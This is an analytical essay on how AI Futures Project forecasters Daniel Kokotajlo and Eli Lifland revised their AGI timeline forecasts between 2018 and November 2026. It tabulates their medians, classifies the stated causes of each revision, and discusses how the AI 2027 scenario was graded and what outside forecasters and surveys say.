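Few people have published an expected date for AGI often enough to study how they revise it. The best-documented cases are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, his colleague at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Both moved their dates earlier for several years, later during 2025, and earlier again in 2026. Their revisions usually continue in the direction of the previous one, as Nordhaus found with economists' forecasts. But many revisions follow a change of method or definition, and there is no outcome yet to score the dates against.

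### Which milestone?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI fully automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent within about a year. The group's later forecasts cover several milestones, most of which come from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software |
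| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or beats the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task |
| Superintelligence | AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional |

When the group gives a date for "AGI", it now means TED-AI.

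Comparing dates for different milestones can understate a revision. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", an older and more demanding milestone than the automated coder, was 2030. By the end of the year, his median for the automated coder was 2032. His timeline had lengthened by more than two years, because the easier milestone should arrive sooner.

### The two records

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists both men's AGI medians up to January 2026. The tables below add the three updates since then and leave out dates on which a forecast stayed the same. The last column sorts the stated reasons for each change into four categories: *news* (new information about the world), *waiting* (time passing without the milestone being reached), *definition* (a change in what the person was forecasting) and *model* (a new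 or corrected method).

| Date | Kokotajlo's median | What he was forecasting | Stated cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (reconstructed) | Human-machine parity | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 (reconstructed) | Human-level AI | None given |
| November 2020 | 2030 | The "point of no return" | None given, but the definition changed |
| August 2021 | 2029 | AGI | None given, but the definition changed |
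| December 2022 | 2027 | AGI | Probably news, from a job at OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI | Model and news |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI | News |
| November 2025 | Around 2030 | AGI | News |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | TED-AI | Model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | TED-AI | News |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | TED-AI if nobody slows AI down | Model and definition |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | The same | News |

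| Date | Lifland's median | What he was forecasting | Stated cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Transformative AI | – |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Not specified | News (MATH and MMLU scores) |
| January 2024 | 2038 | AGI | Probably news |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | AGI | Partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | AGI | Model and news |
| April 2025 | 2031 | AGI | Model |
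| July 2025 | 2033 | AGI | Model and news |
| November 2025 | 2035 | AGI | Model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | TED-AI | News |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | TED-AI if nobody slows AI down | Model and definition |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | The same | News |

The range of 35 to 65 percent covers all the authors of the November update.

Kokotajlo's first two medians are guesses made years later. In 2018 he gave a 30 percent chance of human-machine parity by 2040, which the group thinks "maybe" implied a median of 2070. In early 2020 he raised a similar probability to 40 percent, which became a median of 2050. So a change of 10 percentage points appears as a 20-year revision. The list also gives two dates for when he joined OpenAI, early 2022 and late 2022. Lifland admits he has forgotten exactly why he changed two of his forecasts.

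### What moved the dates

News was at least part of the reason for 12 of the 21 revisions, and a new or corrected model for 8. Neither man gave waiting as a main reason for any revision.

Waiting may nevertheless explain much of Kokotajlo's record. Between December 2022 and January 2026, his median moved about three and a half years, from 2027 to December 2030. Under a constant hazard, waiting alone would have moved it by just over three years, the time that had passed. But the timing doesn't fit, because the median stayed at 2027 for two years and then made the whole move in the next twelve months. Perhaps progress such as the release of GPT-4 cancelled out the effect of waiting in 2023 and 2024, or he may have kept an old date for too long.

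For 2026 there is enough information to estimate the effect. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast episode recorded early that year, Lifland said that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Given that estimate and the median of December 2030, a year without AGI should move the median about eight months later, and three months should move it about two months later, assuming that the hazard doesn't change at the median. In April the median instead moved 18 months earlier, so the news moved it about 20 months earlier than it would otherwise have been.

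With Lifland's median inputs, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one, from the end of 2025, predicted it in December 2031. Most of this five-year change had little to do with news. AI Futures Project divides the difference as follows.

| Change | Years later |
|---|---|
| New estimates of various inputs | About 1 |
| Smaller speed-up from AI that helps with AI research | About 2 |
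| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 |
| Counting the computing power needed for experiments | About 1 |

Only 0.6 years of this came from AI's time horizons growing more slowly than expected. The two-year item partly corrected a mistake. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the effort going into software research, software would improve twice as fast forever, even though new ideas get harder to find. The model also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before AI could fully automate coding.

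A forecaster should correct such mistakes as soon as they notice them, and can't know beforehand which way the date will move. But the resulting revision contains no information about AI. Someone who read the later dates as evidence that progress had slowed would have been mostly wrong.

The April 2026 revision was closer to an ordinary response to new developments. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project cited strong results from new models, faster growth in time horizons, and the new version of METR's test. Kokotajlo also lowered the ability he thought an automated coder would need, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, this change alone brings the date forward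 by about six months.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates a little earlier again in August, to November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland. AI Futures Project also now forecasts what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, its forecasters had not agreed on whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and some had assumed no slowdown. The new forecast is easier to reason about, but nobody will be able to score it if a government does slow AI down.

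### Do the revisions continue in the same direction?

Nineteen revisions followed an earlier revision by the same man, and 15 of them moved the date in the same direction as the one before. If each direction were equally likely every time, 15 or more repeats would happen only about 1 percent of the time. Nordhaus found the same tendency in economists' forecasts.

The evidence is weaker than that 1 percent suggests. Of the 11 revisions made since the start of 2025, which are better documented, 8 went in the same direction as the previous one. That would happen by chance about 11 percent of the time. That figure also assumes that the revisions are independent, but the two men work together, use the same model and read the same reports. Their revisions in April, August and November 2026 all went in the same direction.

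The forecasts are also unevenly spaced, some two months apart and others more than a year, so nobody can tell how many changes of mind are missing. Small changes may not be real. Kokotajlo's "end of 2029" and "around 2030", for example, could be the same forecast. As with any median arrival date, even a perfect forecaster would make some predictable revisions as time passes without AGI. Until the outcome is known, nobody can check whether the earlier forecasts erred in the direction of the later revisions.

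One remark by Kokotajlo is better evidence of inefficiency than the count. On 30 December 2025 he wrote that he had private information pointing toward shorter timelines. He planned to update within one to three months and expected to move his date earlier, but left his median unchanged. A forecaster who expects to move a forecast earlier should normally do so at once. Kokotajlo moved his median 18 months earlier the following April.

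This isn't conclusive either, because he was reporting a median. He might have seen a 70 percent chance of moving the median one year earlier and a 30 percent chance of moving it 2.3 years later, which average to about zero. But he said the information pointed toward shorter timelines "in expectation", so it seems more likely that he was holding back part of a revision until he knew more.

### An old mode and a new median

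In early 2026 the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror reported a delay in the *AI 2027* forecast. AI Futures Project says they compared different kinds of numbers. When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was its authors' *mode*, the single most likely year. The newspapers compared it with the new model's output for median inputs, and the Washington Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new median.

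For a distribution with a long tail of late dates, the mode comes before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 18 percent in 2028, 14 percent in 2029 and smaller chances in each later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, because the cumulative probability first passes 50 percent in that year. If a newspaper reported the mode one year and the median the next, the forecast would appear to have moved back two years even if it had not changed.

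| Kokotajlo's AGI forecast | April 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely year | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 |
| Median | 2028 | December 2030 |

The mode and the median both moved later, so the newspapers were right about the direction. But comparing the old mode with the new median makes the delay look about a year longer than comparing the medians does. Some newspapers also mistook the forecast on the model's website for Kokotajlo's, although it used Lifland's inputs.

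The group was partly to blame, because it put 2027 in the title and did not display its medians prominently. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the group kept the scenario's dates because 2027 was still his mode and changing them would have been annoying. The post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

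Subtracting one median from another can also mislead, because medians of skewed distributions don't add up the way averages do. On AXRP, Lifland gave medians of about 2032 for the automated coder and 2035 for TED-AI, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years.

### Grading *AI 2027*

A detailed scenario makes predictions that people can check before the main event. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened and concluded that AI was advancing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

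| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80 percent success | Central path from the April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

The time-horizon result depends on which prediction one grades. AI advanced at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph the group originally published, which contained a mistake. The overall figure is 58 to 66 percent when averaged by category and 75 percent when averaged across individual predictions, which have a median of 84 percent.

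Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the 65 percent came mainly from measures that are weak evidence of AI's usefulness, such as benchmark scores and data centers. The measure closest to the scenario's central claim, how much AI speeds up AI research, was at only 17 percent of the prediction. One of the graders replied that AI companies' revenue had since passed the scenario's figures. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't show that AI is speeding up research.

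The group raised its estimate of the pace to about 75 percent in July and 70 to 90 percent in August. New data account for part of the increase, but the August grading also dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. One of these was for SWE-bench Verified, where scores had risen by only a fifth of the predicted gain. AI Futures Project describes the change as minor, and there is a case for tracking only current measures. Still, graders should also keep a fixed set of predictions, so that readers can see how much of a better grade comes from the choice of predictions.

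Kokotajlo uses the grade to make forecasts. The group calculates that if AI kept advancing at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. At 60 percent, it would arrive in early 2028. The group's published grades cover a wider range than 60 to 75 percent.

### The November surprise

In August the authors felt "somewhat more confident" than before, because three ways of predicting when the automated coder would arrive gave similar dates. Each extrapolated a different trend: time horizons, AI companies' revenue, or *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

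The simplest version of the uplift method has three inputs. Kokotajlo thought that AI was making programmers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus one therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months per doubling, this takes about 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the same calculation gives November 2027.

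The agreement between the three methods is less reassuring because the inputs are guesses. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his inputs for the full model.

Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues were surprised by METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's August distribution had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November. If the estimate is right, the credibility of a rival model that gave that speed-up a 20 percent chance should rise relative to theirs by a factor of at least five.

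All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50 percent chance before 2029. Lifland's forecast changed more. In August he gave the automated coder a 10 percent chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50 percent chance by January 2030, which implies about 19 percent by the end of 2027 if the probability between those dates is spread evenly. TED-AI should come no earlier than the automated coder, so he can't have given it much more than 19 percent by the end of 2027. By November he gave it at least 35 percent.

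The new forecast draws on several methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

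The earliest date deserves the least trust because it comes from the few simulations in which the August model matched the surprise, and a model that gave the surprise such a low probability may be wrong in other ways. Attempts to find what had gone wrong with the model led to no strong conclusions, but also requiring the simulations to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May gave a later date.

Other forecasters disagree about how much METR's report should change forecasts. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also moved strongly toward shorter timelines, and Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He thinks many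 of the updates were months overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace. If he is right, forecasters had underreacted to earlier news, as a positive correlation between revisions would suggest.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people are now overreacting. He points out that METR's report is about automating AI research and contains no evidence about how quickly this would lead to AI that beats experts in every field. He also doubts that AI explains most of the acceleration, because a company whose researchers become more productive would probably give them more computing power for experiments, which would speed up progress too.

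Tadepalli's best argument concerns the uplift figures. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. He calculates that if the factor were even 7, Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep using the latest AI instead of an older model. He calculates that this implies a factor of only about 1.3.

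These objections weaken the case for TED-AI in 2027 more than the case for moving the dates earlier. METR bases its estimate of the overall acceleration mainly on model scores, not staff polls, and faster progress brings milestones closer whether the cause is AI or extra computing power. But if the cause is extra computing power, there is less reason to expect the acceleration to lead to further acceleration.

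### Forecasters outside the group

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research revised his forecast in a form that is easier to interpret. He gave probabilities that AI will be able to fully automate AI research by each of two fixed dates.

| Deadline | Start of 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
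| Start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |

Under a constant hazard, waiting from January to August would have lowered the first probability from 25 to about 21 percent, so most of the fall came from new evidence that neither larger training runs nor more reinforcement learning had produced the big jump he had thought possible. His probabilities for the two deadlines also show that he had mainly become more doubtful about very early dates, which a single median would not have shown.

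AI researchers give much later dates in surveys. In the 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for all occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116. An AI that was better than people at every task could presumably do every job, so these dates should be close together. AI Futures Project takes this effect of wording as a sign that most of the researchers haven't thought much about the question. The medians were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, but the 2023 survey included researchers from more conferences, so the change doesn't measure how individuals revised their views.

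Some people who follow the subject closely still expect a long wait. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent.

The outcome will be only limited evidence of who was right. If we take Kokotajlo's probability as 50 percent, an intelligence explosion before 2029 would favor him over Erdil by 2.5 to 1, and the absence of one would favor Erdil by 1.6 to 1.

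### Responsive or unstable?

The group believes it is following the evidence. It subtitled its April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In December, Kokotajlo had said he would move his date earlier if benchmark trends kept up their pace or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. If revenue only doubled, he would see that as evidence for later dates. Time horizons and revenue then grew quickly, and he moved his date earlier.

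The reversals look less dramatic as probabilities. Kokotajlo's median in January 2025 was 2027, which implies about a 50 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2027. That probability was about 20 percent in early 2026 and, if he is at the top of the group's range, 65 percent in November. The movement, or sum of squared revisions, is 0.3² + 0.45² = 0.29. A good forecaster who starts at 50 percent should expect a total of 0.25 by the time the question resolves. His total is already slightly higher, but a single series of forecasts would need far more movement to be suspicious.

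The case for calling the method unstable is that its dates depend heavily on choices that data can't yet settle. In December, Kokotajlo found that the automated coder would arrive five years later if time horizons grew exponentially instead of at a rate that itself increases. Lifland told AXRP that this assumption can greatly affect the result and that there isn't much data for choosing it. Outsiders had also found faults in the 2025 model. Lifland accepts several that a critic called titotal pointed out, but rejects titotal's view that such modelling has little value. He says the group doesn't simply trust its models, and his own date for a superhuman coder was 2030 when the model gave December 2028.

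In August 2026, Lifland still thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date. By November, he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced milestone, in 2027.

Both readings fit part of the record. The dates moved later in 2025 largely because the forecasters repaired their model, and earlier in 2026 largely because of faster progress. Neither reading makes the revisions unreasonable, but the repairs should have made the forecasters less certain. In August, Kokotajlo's 80 percent interval for the automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, a little over three years. Eight months earlier, with Lifland's inputs, improvements to the model alone had moved a similar milestone by more than the width of that interval. Lifland's interval, from June 2027 to October 2070, leaves much more room for another mistake of that size.
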